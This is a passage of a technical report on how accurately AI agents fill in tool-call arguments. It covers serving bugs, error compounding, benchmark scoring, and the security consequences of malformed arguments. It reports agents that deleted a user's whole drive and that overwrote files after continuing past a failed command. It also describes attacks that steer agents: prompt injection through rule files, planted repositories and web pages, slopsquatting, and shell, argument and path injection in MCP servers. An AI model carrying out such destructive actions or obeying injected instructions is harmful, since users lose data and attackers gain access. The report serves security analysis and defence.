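Several settings can cause such differences. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists context-length limits, safety filters and quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory. In Kimi's account of the verifier, many of the strange benchmark scores users reported came from wrong decoding settings, which control how randomly each token is chosen. Moonshot also tested various providers and found widespread differences from its official service. Moonshot sells that service and so has a commercial interest in the comparison,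 but the developers of one of the weaker systems independently confirmed the problem.

vLLM is open-source software that many companies use to serve models. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how a developer ran an earlier Kimi K2 model on it and sent it the verifier's requests. On 4,000 requests, the official API had made 1,286 tool calls, all of them schema-valid. The model on vLLM made 248, of which 218 were valid. The developer traced the failures to three bugs:

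1. The text sent to the model lacked the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Kimi's template, which lays out the conversation as text, adds this marker only if the serving software passes it a certain option. For security reasons, vLLM passed only options that the template's code declared openly, and this one wasn't declared. Without the marker, the model often continued the conversation as plain text and never made a call.
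2. vLLM converted an empty message into a list containing an empty piece of text. Kimi's template expected plain text, so it printed the list's programming notation into the conversation, which confused the model.
3. The parser discarded good calls because of their identifiers. Kimi's format requires an identifier such as `functions.search:2`, but the model sometimes wrote `search:2`, usually after seeing a similar identifier earlier in the conversation. vLLM's parser failed on the missing prefix and dropped the whole call. The official API avoids this by renaming old identifiers before the model sees them.

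Moonshot's team corrected the template, and the developer proposed changes to vLLM's parser. On the next run, the number of valid calls rose from the original 218 to 1,007 according to the post's results table, or 971 according to its text.

However, the share of calls that satisfied the schema fell from 88 percent before the fixes to 76 percent afterwards. The broken version made so few calls that it had few chances to make an invalid one, so it would have ranked above the repaired version on schema accuracy alone.

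Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the current request didn't offer, such as an image generator from earlier in the conversation. The model itself makes this error, but Moonshot's official service prevents it with constrained decoding, which limits the model's output to tokens allowed by a given grammar or schema. Here, that means it can call only the tools in the request. The official API's perfect score is therefore partly due to its software, and downloading the same weights doesn't provide that safeguard.

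### How errors add up over a long task

Suppose an agent has the same chance *p* of getting each call right, and its errors are independent. The chance that it gets all *n* calls in a task right is *p* to the power *n*. At 99 percent accuracy, the chance of getting fifty calls right in a row is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, so about four in ten fifty-call tasks would contain at least one wrong call. The share of these tasks without errors would be only 8 percent at 95 percent accuracy, but 95 percent at 99.9 percent accuracy.

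Real errors are seldom independent. If an agent misunderstands one task in a hundred and gets every call in it wrong, but makes no other errors, 99 percent of its calls are correct and 99 percent of its tasks contain no error. Fewer tasks would be free of errors if the same number of wrong calls were spread independently. But one mistake can also cause others. If Ana's agent picks the wrong commit from the output of `git_log`, its next `git_diff` call will use the wrong `target` even if the agent copies the identifier perfectly.

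Per-call accuracies can still be multiplied when the calls aren't independent, as long as each accuracy is measured after a correct history. *CONFETTI* (Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues, 2025) scores chains of calls this way, in conversations that people wrote to be difficult. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, scored 35 percent across the whole test but 21 percent on chains of two calls.

In *Towards Reliable Benchmarking*, Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues (2025) tested complete chains of calls using artificial functions with random names. The model had to work out which functions to call, and in what order, to find a target number. GPT-5 found it in 72.5 percent of tasks that needed five functions, 38.2 percent of those with ten and 15.0 percent of those with twenty. If its success per call had stayed the same as in the five-function tasks, the last two figures would have been about 53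 and 28 percent. The longer tasks were therefore harder than their length alone implies, though the connections between their functions were also more complicated.

An agent could do worse on long tasks because the growing context makes every call harder, or because its own mistakes spoil later calls. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate the two. The model starts with a whole number and follows a rule that determines which tool to pass it to, depending on whether the number is even or odd. The tool performs a calculation with hidden constants and returns a new number. The model then repeats the process with the new number, for up to eight calls in total.

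Each model did the tasks under two conditions. In one, the researchers supplied a correct history before every step, even if the model had just made a mistake. In the other, the model continued from its own earlier calls. For llama-3.1-8b, a small model, the share of correct steps was:

| Calls in the task | With a correct history | With its own history |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
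| 2 | 0.692 | 0.592 |
| 4 | 0.600 | 0.365 |
| 6 | 0.572 | 0.179 |
| 8 | 0.543 | 0.174 |

Over six calls, the longer context modestly reduced accuracy, from 0.700 to 0.572. The model's own mistakes reduced it by a further 69 percent, to 0.179. The second small model, allam-2-7b, lost almost the same share at that length, but this was because it tended to choose the opposite tool from the one the rule required, so it was hardly doing the task.

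The stronger models made few errors. qwen3.6-27b made none in 298 steps with its own history, but that result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 1 percent. The arithmetic above shows how errors at that rate add up over fifty calls. The largest Llama model tested, with 70 billion weights, had a 19 percent loss at six calls.

The evidence is limited to five open-weight models, most with small samples. Each model completed between 49 and 273 tasks, and only llama-3.1-8b reached eight calls, in 23 tasks. The tasks were also artificial, since each argument was a single number from the previous result, which the models always copied correctly. In all 389 errors they made after a correct history, they chose the wrong tool. The study therefore shows how choosing the wrong tool makes later arguments wrong, but it hardly tests a model's ability to fill in arguments.

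### Why a fixed reference hides recovery

The drop to 0.179 also depends on how Noorain and colleagues scored the calls. A model couldn't get credit for recovering after its first mistake, so the fact that none of the 869 later steps across all the models counted as correct doesn't show that models never recover.

Suppose the correct first tool returns 412, but the model calls another tool, which returns 87. The reference for the second step is a call with the argument 412. The model has never seen that number and can't calculate it, because the tools' constants are hidden. Even if it applies the rule to 87 perfectly, the scorer marks its call wrong. Its later calls can match the reference only by coincidence, with a chance of about 1 in 100,000 at each step. A model that often corrects itself would therefore get the same score as one that never does.

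A simple calculation gives much of the same drop. If llama-3.1-8b had a 0.572 chance of being right at each of six steps, and every step after a mistake scored zero, its average score would be 0.215. That is close to the measured 0.179, even though the calculation uses no data on how well the model works after an error.

A statistical analysis can hide this problem. Noorain and colleagues fitted a statistical model to estimate how badly a mistake damages later calls, on a scale from 0 to 1. The scoring rule fixed the true value at 1, but the estimates were 0.92 for one model and 0.73 for the other, and the standard diagnostics did not reveal the error.

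To fix this, the researchers judged each call against the value the model actually held. If the model held 87, the call was correct if it chose the right tool for 87 and passed on 87. They had saved every response, so they could rescore the experiment without running the models again. By this measure, a mistake reduced later accuracy by 15 percent (range 2 to 27) for llama-3.1-8b and 32 percent (range 7 to 50) for allam-2-7b. Both estimates are uncertain, but they suggest that most of the apparent damage came from scoring against the unreachable reference.

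Because this kind of scoring has no single right answer for each call, the scorer takes more work to build and results from different systems are harder to compare. A high score also no longer means that the agent completed the task. If Ana asks for a comparison with `staging` and the agent starts with `production`, it could summarise the wrong changes accurately and get full marks for every later step. Noorain and colleagues report both scores and treat agreement with the fixed reference as the main one.

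They argue that the problem affects syntax-tree matching and execution matching in general, but they tested it only with hidden constants. In ordinary work the correct value is often still available, so Ana's agent could notice its mistake and run `git_diff` again with `staging`. A benchmark that checks only the final state could then give it credit. The problem is most serious when a benchmark compares every call in a long chain with a fixed list.

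### Why silent errors often do more harm

When a server rejects a call before acting on it, the agent receives a signal that something is wrong, and the failed call leaves no misleading result in its context. The missing parameters in *AgentEscapeBench* were errors of this kind, because the server returned feedback on each one. They used time and tokens, but the agent had a chance to correct them.

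A schema-valid call with the wrong value produces no such warning, and the model may use the result in its next call. Yeats and colleagues note that standard logging may not record this type of error either, so a developer who counts error messages could think the agent is working well.

In a test by Maekawa and colleagues, functions returned a random wrong number when they got a wrong input, and the model received no error message. None of GPT-5's 6,054 errors involved a nonexistent function or the wrong number of arguments. In 80 percent of them, GPT-5 supplied a value it couldn't have known yet, because it hadn't called the function that would return it. In the other 20 percent, the correct value was available but GPT-5 used a different one.

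GPT-5's success rate on five-function tasks with misleading extra functions rose from 62.5 to 81.3 percent when each function's result also restated all the values found so far. The restatement added no new information, so part of the problem was keeping track of earlier values.

A rejected call can still cause harm. Some servers complete part of an operation before they detect a problem, so a second attempt may repeat that part. An agent may also respond to an error by guessing until the server accepts something. If git rejects the fabricated `v2.0`, the agent may try `v1.9`, which does exist, and Ana gets a comparison that looks correct but uses a release nobody chose.

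## Which malformed arguments are dangerous

Most malformed arguments do no harm, because the tool server rejects them and the agent tries again. An argument is dangerous when the receiving program acts on it and does something the user didn't want or the agent had no permission to do. Some malformed arguments have this effect, but so do many well-formed ones.

### Four questions about an argument

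A schema check tests only whether an argument fits the schema. It doesn't test whether the argument is the kind of value the receiving program is designed to handle, whether it is what the user wanted, or whether the agent is permitted to send it. Those depend on how the receiving program works, what the user asked for, and rules that someone has to write down.

The answers often differ, as in these invented cases:

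| Argument | Fits the schema? | Kind of value the program expects? | What the user wanted? | Permitted? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "5" as text, where `git_log` requires a whole number | No | Only if the program converts text to numbers | Yes | Yes |
| A string that starts with a hyphen, as the `target` of `git_diff` | Yes | No, git may read it as an option | No | Depends on what the option does |
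| The account number of the wrong supplier in a payment | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if the agent may pay any supplier |
| A command to delete `/home/ana/shop old`, without quotation marks | Yes | Yes | No | Not by Ana, but her account has the right to delete the folder |

In the last case, Ana has asked the agent to delete an old copy of her project, stored at `/home/ana/shop old`. A command line treats a space as the end of an argument unless the space is inside quotation marks. Without them, the deletion program receives two paths, `/home/ana/shop`, which is her current project, and `old`.

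Only the number sent as text breaks the schema, and it is the least harmful value in the table. A strict server returns an error, while a lenient one converts the value and lists five commits, as Ana asked. The string with the hyphen is also malformed, because git expects a version name there. The payment and the deletion aren't malformed, but they could harm Ana the most. The account and the folder both exist, so there is no reason for the bank or the operating system to reject the calls.

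Many systems grant permission for a whole tool, whatever argument values the agent passes. A host that allows the agent to use `git_diff` may forward any `target` value, including an option that makes git do something other than compare versions.

### Damage without an attacker

A wrong path can destroy data even if nobody intends harm. In November 2025, the photographer and graphic designer Tassos M was building a program to sort photos in Antigravity, Google's coding software, where an AI agent writes code and runs commands. The agent set out to clear the project's cache, a folder of temporary files, but ran the deletion command on his entire D: drive, according to AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D*. TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized* reports that the agent was in Turbo mode, which lets it run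 commands without asking.

Tassos M couldn't recover the files, but Slashdot's *Google's Vibe Coding Platform Deletes Entire Drive* (2025) reports that he had backed up most of them on another drive. Google said it was investigating. After reviewing its own logs, the agent attributed the deletion to a path parsing error, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. This is weak evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation for a failure whether or not it is correct. Missing quotation marks could have cut the path short, but this is unconfirmed.

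In July 2025, the product manager Anuraag Gupta lost files to Gemini CLI, a command-line agent from Google. He had asked it to move the files from his coding experiments to a new folder. According to AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if the folder existed. Its next moves overwrote all but one of the files. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can give the file the folder's name instead, so each move may have overwritten the previous file.

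The Antigravity agent sent the wrong path. Gupta's agent apparently sent the destination he had asked for, which would have been right if the earlier command had worked. Whether an argument is malformed can therefore depend on the state of the disk when the call arrives. Both accounts come mainly from the users and what the agents wrote afterwards, and they don't show how common such losses are.

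### From an imprecise call to an attack

These accidents needed only an agent with access to files and a call that didn't fit the situation. An attacker needs more. The claim that imprecise calls create an attack surface (a set of points where an attacker can affect a system) has three premises:

1. Models send values that the tool did not expect.
2. Some programs give those values a meaning instead of rejecting them.
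3. Someone else can predict or influence the values.

There is good evidence that models send unexpected values. Even the best model that Yeats and colleagues tested gave a wrong value or type in about 7 percent of its answers. But these were ordinary mistakes on harmless tasks, and the error rates don't show how many of the wrong values would have been dangerous in a real program.

Whether an unexpected value has a meaning depends on the program that receives it. Git may act on a `target` that starts with a hyphen unless the server rejects it first, as the official server does. Programs that accept shell commands, file paths or web addresses can interpret a very wide range of strings. A package installer looks up whatever name it receives.

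The premise about other people is the hardest to satisfy. If Ana's agent misspells a branch name once, a stranger gains nothing, because nobody could have prepared for that mistake. An attacker has to know in advance what the model will get wrong, or cause it to send a value the attacker has chosen.

An attacker can often cause a malformed argument, because the model reads text that other people wrote. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) studies attacks through a rule file, which contains the coding guidelines that an agent receives with the user's request. The attacker adds an instruction to an otherwise harmless rule file so that the agent replaces a package the task needs with the attacker's own.

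The main objection to the claim is that an attacker who can choose the value doesn't need the model to make a mistake. The paper's title mentions hallucination, but the agent in this attack gets the name from the rule file. The better the agent follows written instructions, the more reliably it may use that name. The resulting call is schema-valid, and the name is the kind of value an installer expects, so a perfectly accurate model might send it too.

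*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) supports the objection. It found that coding agents follow the installation instructions in a project's documentation without questioning the packages' names, sources or versions, and install packages from untrusted sources almost unconditionally. An attacker who can change the documentation therefore gains little from inventing a plausible package name, since the agent will accept an untrusted source anyway. If Ana asks her agent to follow compromised setup notes and it copies every value correctly, its calls would get full marks on a benchmark even though they install the attacker's package.

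Given this objection, the claim that inaccuracy makes agents exploitable holds only for attacks that need the model to make a mistake the attacker can predict. Invented package names are the strongest example.

### How an invented package name becomes an attack

A package is a bundle of code that programmers can install and use. Python programmers usually get packages from a registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers from npm. Anyone with an email address can publish on either, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads, as Churilov (2026) explains in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*.

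Suppose Ana asks her agent to add a feature, and the agent runs an install command with a package name it made up. If the registry has no such package, the command fails and Ana loses a few seconds. But an attacker may have sent the same model similar requests, noticed the invented name and registered a package under it. In that case, the command downloads the attacker's code, which can run during installation. The argument is identical in both cases, so a schema check can't distinguish them.

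This attack is called slopsquatting, a term that Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation introduced in April 2025, according to Root.cz's *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem*. The name combines "AI slop" with typosquatting, an older attack that relies on people mistyping popular names. Slopsquatting relies instead on errors that a model makes for many users.

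The researcher Bar Lanyado put 2,500 programming questions to several models and found that they repeatedly suggested a nonexistent package, `huggingface-cli`. He then published a harmless package under that name. Willison reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. Automated systems that copy or scan new packages also download them, so the number of people who followed a model's suggestion was probably lower.

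### How often models invent packages

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) made the first large measurement of how often models invent package names, in *We Have a Package for You!*. They had 16 models generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Of the 2.23 million packages the models named, 19.7 percent didn't exist, with 205,474 distinct names among them. Commercial models averaged 5.2 percent and open-source models 21.7 percent.

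To see whether the invented package names were predictable, the researchers took 500 prompts that had produced one and ran each prompt ten more times. In 43 percent of cases the same name came back all ten times, and in 39 percent the name never came back. An attacker can therefore find the stable names by repeating a question. But 81 percent of the distinct names were each produced by only one of the models, which suggests the attacker has to study the model the victims use.

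These rates measure recommendations, and a person or an agent would still have to install the package for an attack to succeed. Only about 7 percent of the models' outputs contained an install command. The researchers also asked each model which packages its code or the task required.

Later results depend heavily on which models the researchers chose. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) found rates from 0.22 to 46 percent, according to Root.cz. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average of 24.7 percent for Python across eight models, some of them very small. Wrongly counting modules that come with Python as invented packages would have raised that average to 32.3 percent.

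Churilov gave the prompts from the 2024 study to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and checked the names against the live registries:

| Model | Invented names, as a share of packages named | Answers with an invented name, as a share of all answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
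| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini ranks last by one measure and first by the other. It declined or gave no usable code for 31.5 percent of the prompts, and those answers couldn't contain an invented package. The rates of invented packages are close to those of the commercial models in 2024, so two years of development brought no clear improvement among the best models. The open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, is now in the same range as the others.

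The figures in the table come from the fourth version of Churilov's paper and are about a fifth lower than those in the first three. The largest correction was for many valid package names that the earlier versions had counted as invented. A Python program may load a package under a different name from the one used to install it. For example, PyYAML loads as `yaml`. The corrected rates could still be too low, because the prompts have been public since January 2025 and the models may have seen them in training.

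All five models invented 104 names in common. These are under 5 percent of the 2,282 different names in the study, but they account for 42 percent of all the times a model named a nonexistent package. An attacker who registered one of them could therefore reach users of several companies' models. But some of the names are useless to an attacker. Four are in a part of npm that belongs to an organisation, and PyPI blocks some names and treats certain spellings as the same name.

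### Invented skills and repositories

The package studies mostly examined code and recommendations. Two studies from July 2026 looked at agents that fetch material themselves.

In *Skills That Don't Exist*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied recommendations of skills, which are installable bundles of instructions that teach an agent to do a task. They sent 15,000 prompts to 12 setups, eight of them agents, and looked for every recommended skill in public registries and on GitHub. On average, 36.9 percent of the distinct skill names an agent recommended didn't exist. This rate isn't directly comparable with the package rates, because each name counts only once, however often an agent recommends it.

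The average across the setups was 29.4 percent when a suitable skill existed and 43.1 percent on real questions from developers, many of which had no matching skill. The prompts told the models to return an empty list if they were unsure. Most setups could also search the web, but searching for an invented name such as `text-editor-tool` returns many pages about text editors, which seem to confirm that the name is real. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the same question ten times, it gave its most common invented name 7.8 times on average.

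A model asked to check the skill names did no better than chance, with a balanced accuracy of 51 percent. But in Spracklen and colleagues' study, three of four models recognised their own invented packages more than 75 percent of the time. Skills are much newer than packages, so most of the models had probably seen few real skill names in training.

Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, examined how coding agents handle a common request, copying a project from GitHub. A GitHub address contains both the owner's name and the project's name, but users often give only the project's name, so the agent has to fill in the owner. For recent projects that were popular on GitHub, the models invented the owner 92 percent of the time. An attacker can register some of these wrong addresses in advance.

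The researchers used wrong addresses they controlled to host projects containing instructions for the agents. Coding agents fetched the planted project in 7 to 20 of 20 trials, depending on the product, and carried out the planted instructions in 20 to 65 percent of all trials. These rates don't apply to ordinary requests, because the researchers chose projects for which models tend to name the wrong owner. But the trials show that a model's own error can bring an attacker's text into its context without the attacker contacting the user.

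Checking that a package name exists would not solve the problem. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built a detector for suspicious package names and tried it on 300 prompts. Half of the names it flagged were already on PyPI, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. An installer accepts such a name without an error, so the mistake can be found only by comparing the package with what the user wanted.

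### Have attackers used invented names?

About six months after the models produced the 2,282 invented names, Churilov found that someone had registered 25 of them, or about 1 percent. One of these packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Two others were empty. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of the other 22, some of which may belong to researchers or to people who reserved a name to protect it.

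The list of shared names had been public by mistake for most of that time, so Churilov could also test whether publishing the names attracts attackers. People registered the published names no more often than comparable unpublished ones. But the test was too small to reliably detect anything less than a rise from 1 percent to about 10 percent.

The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the study and that the registries had since cleared. Attackers did not necessarily choose those names because a model had suggested them.

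In October 2025, the security company Koi Security exposed PhantomRaven, a campaign whose malicious package names it linked to slopsquatting. Root.cz describes PhantomRaven as one of the first large public campaigns to show the pattern.

A case from January 2026 shows how an invented name can spread. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen found 237 GitHub repositories with instructions to run `react-codeshift`, an npm package that did not exist. The name appears to combine two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. Eriksen traced it to a batch of 47 skills written by a language model and uploaded in October 2025, apparently without review. Other users then copied the files.

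Eriksen registered the name before an attacker did. After the usual first-day burst of automated downloads, the package still had one to four downloads a day, which he attributed to agents following the skills. That is plausible, but the download counts don't identify who made the requests. Eriksen works for Aikido, which sells security software, and he reports no victims.

This case makes the distinction between a model's mistake and an accurate copy less sharp. The model that wrote the skills made the mistake, and any agent that later ran the command followed its instructions exactly. A more accurate agent would have avoided the package only if it also checked where the name came from.

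### When two programs read the same call differently

An attack can also exploit a difference in how two programs parse the same message. Suppose Ana's company places a gateway between its agents and tool servers to block forbidden calls. The gateway protects the company only if it parses each message the same way as the server that executes it.

The MCP software kit for the Go programming language broke this condition. OSV's *CVE-2026-27896* (2026), a public record of the flaw, reports that versions before 1.3.1 ignored capitalization in field names. The kit therefore accepted `Method` and `METHOD` as well as the `method` field that MCP defines. GCVE's *GHSA-WVJ2-96WP-FQ3F* (2026) adds that the kit treated two unusual characters as the letters s and k. A gateway that looked only for the exact name could miss a field that the server then acted on.

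MITRE's *CVE-2026-27896* (2026) describes a flaw that could let a malicious program at the other end of the connection bypass such inspection. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed no known exploitation on the day the flaw became public, but attackers may have exploited it later. The flaw concerned the wrapper around a call, which software normally writes, so a model that fills in the call's arguments badly wouldn't trigger it.

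Other software between the model and the tool can change what a call means:

- Automatic repair completes broken JSON. If the model's output stops partway through `/home/ana/shop/cache`, a repair program that adds the missing quotation mark and brackets could produce a valid call for `/home/ana/shop`.
- Type coercion converts a value to the type a program expects. This is harmless when "5" becomes 5, but Python's basic conversion turns the text "false" into true, because it treats any non-empty text as true.
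- Duplicate keys give one parameter two values. The JSON standard advises against them without forbidding them, and programs differ in which value they keep. A checker could approve one `target` while the server uses the other.

These examples follow from how the software works, but it is unclear how often they cause damage in real agents or whether an attacker has ever used them against one. The Go flaw is better documented, but it is a single case. MCP's rule that the header and the message must name the same tool prevents one kind of mismatch between a gateway and a server.

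## Arguments read as commands, file paths or web addresses

The Go flaw arose because a gateway and a tool server could parse the same message differently. A similar mismatch can occur one step later, between the tool server and the program it calls. The server passes on an argument as data, such as a branch name or a web address, but the program can also interpret it as an instruction.

### From source to sensitive operation

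Security researchers describe these flaws as a path through a program's code from a source, where a value enters from outside, to a sink, an operation that can do damage if it receives the wrong value. Running a command, opening a file and sending a web request are sinks. Researchers call a value from an untrusted source "tainted", and it stays tainted while the code copies it, joins it to other text or passes it to another function. A taint-style vulnerability lets a tainted value reach a sink without an adequate check.

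In a tool server, the source is a tool's parameter. When Ana's agent calls `git_diff`, the handler passes `target` from the message to a function that puts it into a git command. A check at any point on this route can make the value safe, but it has to suit the sink. For example, checking that a string is a valid web address helps before a web request but doesn't protect a shell command.

Sun and colleagues' scanner, VIPER-MCP, looks for such paths automatically. It treats every tool parameter as a source and lists 93 sinks for JavaScript and TypeScript and 274 for Python. It raises an alert when a value can travel from a parameter to a sink without a suitable check.

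By this definition, a tool whose stated purpose is to run any command has no flaw, so Sun and colleagues exclude such tools. An agent with one of these tools may be in more danger than an agent with a flawed file converter, but the danger comes from the access the user has granted, not from a bug.

### Shell command injection

A shell is the program that interprets the lines people type at a command line. It splits each line at the spaces, which is why the unquoted path `/home/ana/shop old` turned into two paths. It also gives some characters special meanings. In a Unix shell, `&` ends one command, and the shell treats whatever follows as another.

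The security company Snyk illustrates the problem with a small tool that lists the contents of a folder. In Snyk's *Prompt Injection Meets MCP* (2025), the tool inserts the path into a line of text and gives the line to a shell, as in the first line below. The second line does the same job without a shell:

```python
os.system(f"ls {path}")        # a shell interprets the whole line
subprocess.run(["ls", path])   # ls receives the path as one value
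```

Suppose Ana keeps her research notes in a folder called `/home/ana/R&D`. With the first version, the shell tries to list `/home/ana/R`, which doesn't exist, and then looks for a program called `D`, so Ana gets two error messages. In an attack known as shell command injection, someone who can choose the path would put a working command after the `&`, and the shell would run it with all the rights of the tool server. This is possible because the code builds the command by joining text, so the shell can't distinguish the part the developer wrote from the rest.

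Snyk found a case in `aws-mcp-server`, which lets an agent manage services in Amazon's cloud. One of its tools took a complete command as a string. The server checked that the string started with `aws`, the name of Amazon's command-line program, and that it didn't directly call certain critical services. But the string could contain a legitimate Amazon command followed by any other command.

Snyk's researchers tried the attack in Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent. They hid an instruction in a project file, then the user asked for a list of storage folders. The agent's call started with the right command and ended with the attacker's addition, which was harmless in this test. Cursor did ask the user to approve the call, but the start of the call looked normal, and Snyk expects most people would have clicked "yes". Public databases of security flaws list this one as CVE-2025-5277. The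 maintainer's first fix left some of the vulnerable code in place, and a complete fix followed after Snyk pointed this out.

Sun and colleagues found another case in bytebot, an open-source agent that operates a desktop computer and has about 11,000 stars on GitHub. Its file-writing tool takes a destination path and the file's contents. The handler inserts the path into shell commands that run with administrator rights, without checking or escaping it first. An attacker who controls the path can therefore take over the container, the isolated environment where bytebot runs. The container partly protects the rest of the machine, but the attacker can still use any files and accounts the agent has inside it.

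Nothing in the description of bytebot's tool indicates this. Someone reviewing an agent's tools would probably worry about one called "run command" long before one called "write file", although here both invoke a shell.

### Argument injection in the official git server

Passing a value directly to a program, without a shell, prevents shell command injection, but the program still has to interpret the value. Most command-line programs accept options as well as data, and they usually recognise an option by its leading hyphen. In argument injection, a program interprets a data value as an option.

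Anthropic's official git server, `mcp-server-git`, had this flaw until December 2025. The official advisory for CVE-2025-68144, MITRE's *mcp-server-git argument injection* (2025), covers `git_diff` and `git_checkout`, a tool for switching branches. Both passed their arguments to git unchecked. The advisory's example of a dangerous value for `git_diff` is `--output=/path/to/file`. Git has an option called `--output`, which saves a comparison to a file instead of displaying it. With the old server, an attack would have worked like this:

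1. The agent sends a schema-valid `git_diff` call with the example value as `target`.
2. The server puts the string into its git command, in the place meant for a branch or commit.
3. Git finds the leading hyphens and treats the string as an option.
4. Since the command no longer names a version to compare with, git makes its default comparison. It writes the result to the file in the option and replaces what was there.

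The file could be any that the server's account can change, such as Ana's settings or a document. The attacker chooses the file but has less control over its new contents, because git fills it with a comparison of files in the project. Someone who contributes to the project could influence those contents too.

Yarden Porat, a researcher at the security company Cyata, found the flaw. The timeline in Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* shows that Anthropic received an earlier report, about other problems in the server, on 24 June 2025. That report was marked "informative" the next day, meaning it required no fix. Cyata reported the `git_diff` flaw on 6 July. Anthropic accepted the report in September and committed a fix on 17 December, 164 days after the report, adding the server's check for a leading hyphen.

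*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) instead classes this flaw as command injection, describes an argument that makes a shell run the attacker's own command, and rates it Critical. The advisory is the better source, since it comes from the project that wrote and repaired the code. It classes the flaw as argument injection and describes only the overwriting of files. It also scores the flaw as causing no loss of confidentiality, which would make little sense if an attacker could run any command, because a command can read files as easily as damage them.

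The advisory's score is 6.3 out of 10, or Medium. NVD's *CVE-2025-68144 Detail* (2025), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, shows the same score and no separate assessment by the database's staff. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) lists 7.1, or High, under an older version of the scoring system. Both scores are below the 9.0 needed for a Critical rating.

Cyata did achieve code execution, which may explain some of the confusion, but its attack involved another flaw in the same server. OSV's *mcp-server-git's unrestricted git_init tool allows repository creation at arbitrary filesystem locations* covers that flaw, CVE-2025-68143. The `git_init` tool could create a git repository in any folder the server could access. Git can be set up to run a program on files when someone adds them to a repository, so an attacker who could also write files in that folder could make git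 run a program of their choice. The attacker could write those files through a separate file-writing server on the same agent. Anthropic removed `git_init`.

### Path traversal in the same server

In path traversal, an argument makes a program access a file or folder outside the area it is supposed to stay in. The classic version starts from a permitted folder and uses references to the parent folder to get outside it. In the git server, an ordinary path without such references could reach outside the permitted area.

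Starting the server with the `--repository` flag is supposed to limit it to one repository. MITRE's *mcp-server-git has missing path validation when using --repository flag* (2025), the advisory for CVE-2025-68145, reports that older versions did not check whether the `repo_path` in later calls was inside that repository. Suppose Ana's company limited the server to `/home/ana/shop`, and the payroll department's repository was on the same machine. If the server's account could open the payroll folder, a call with that folder as `repo_path` would have worked. `git_diff` would have returned lines from the payroll files, and other tools could have changed them.

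The payroll path is a well-formed argument that is not permitted. An attacker could exploit the missing check, but an agent that confused two repositories would have crossed the same boundary by mistake, and nobody would have seen an error message.

He et al. attribute this flaw to incomplete normalisation, the step that converts different spellings of a path to one standard form. According to the advisory, the problem was more basic: the server didn't compare `repo_path` with the permitted repository at all. An administrator who had named one repository had good reason to believe that the limit applied, and would have discovered otherwise only by trying to get around it. The repaired server works out the real locations of the requested and permitted folders before it runs git.

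Markdownify, a community server that converts documents and web pages to Markdown, a simple text format, had a related flaw. One of its tools took a file path and returned the file's text. Snyk found that it would do this for any file the server could read, including private keys and stored passwords (CVE-2025-5273). In a demonstration, hidden instructions in a web page led an agent to read a system file with this tool and then send the contents to another address with a second, official tool for fetching web pages. The second tool worked as intended, and the leak was possible because the agent could use both.

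### Forged requests through Markdownify

A tool that fetches web pages can be vulnerable to server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send a request that the attacker couldn't send directly. Networks often have services that only machines inside them can reach, such as administration pages. Some of these services require no password because their owners assume that every visitor is an insider, so they would also accept requests from a tool server on the same network.

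Markdownify's tool `webpage-to-markdown` takes a web address, fetches the page and returns it as text. According to Shi and colleagues, the original code checked only that the address wasn't empty. If Ana's company ran the server on an office machine, the tool would fetch a page from an internal wage system if given its address. The page's text would then enter the model's context, and a later call could send it out of the company.

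The flaw, CVE-2025-5276, also affected Markdownify's tools for Bing searches and YouTube pages. The record at GCVE (2025) describes an attacker who writes a prompt that makes these tools send requests and return the responses. It rates the flaw High, with a score of 7.4 or 8.2 depending on the scoring system's version.

Snyk reported the problem on 6 May 2025, and the maintainer accepted a fix the next day. The new code allowed only ordinary web addresses and refused private IP addresses, which are reserved for internal networks. Shi and colleagues quote a user who soon commented that the check was minimal and had all the weaknesses of the project it was taken from. In July, Snyk still described the issue as fixed.

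The user was right. Snyk's *Server-side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting mcp-markdownify-server package, versions* (2025), published in December, lists a new flaw, CVE-2025-65512, as a bypass of the earlier fix. It has two parts:

- An attacker could get past the check with a host name. People normally write web addresses with names, and the software looks up the numerical address when it makes the request. A name that looks public can lead to a private address.
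- The server followed redirects without checking them. A redirect is a reply that tells a program to fetch a different address. An attacker could supply a public address that passed the check and then redirect the server to an internal one.

In both cases, the server checked the text of the argument, but the risk depended on which machine the request finally reached. A stricter schema would not have helped, because the address the model sent could be ordinary.

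The public record, revised in August 2026, lists versions before 1.0.0 as vulnerable to the original flaw. Snyk's entry for the bypass listed no fixed version, and it is unclear whether 1.0.0 fixes the bypass.

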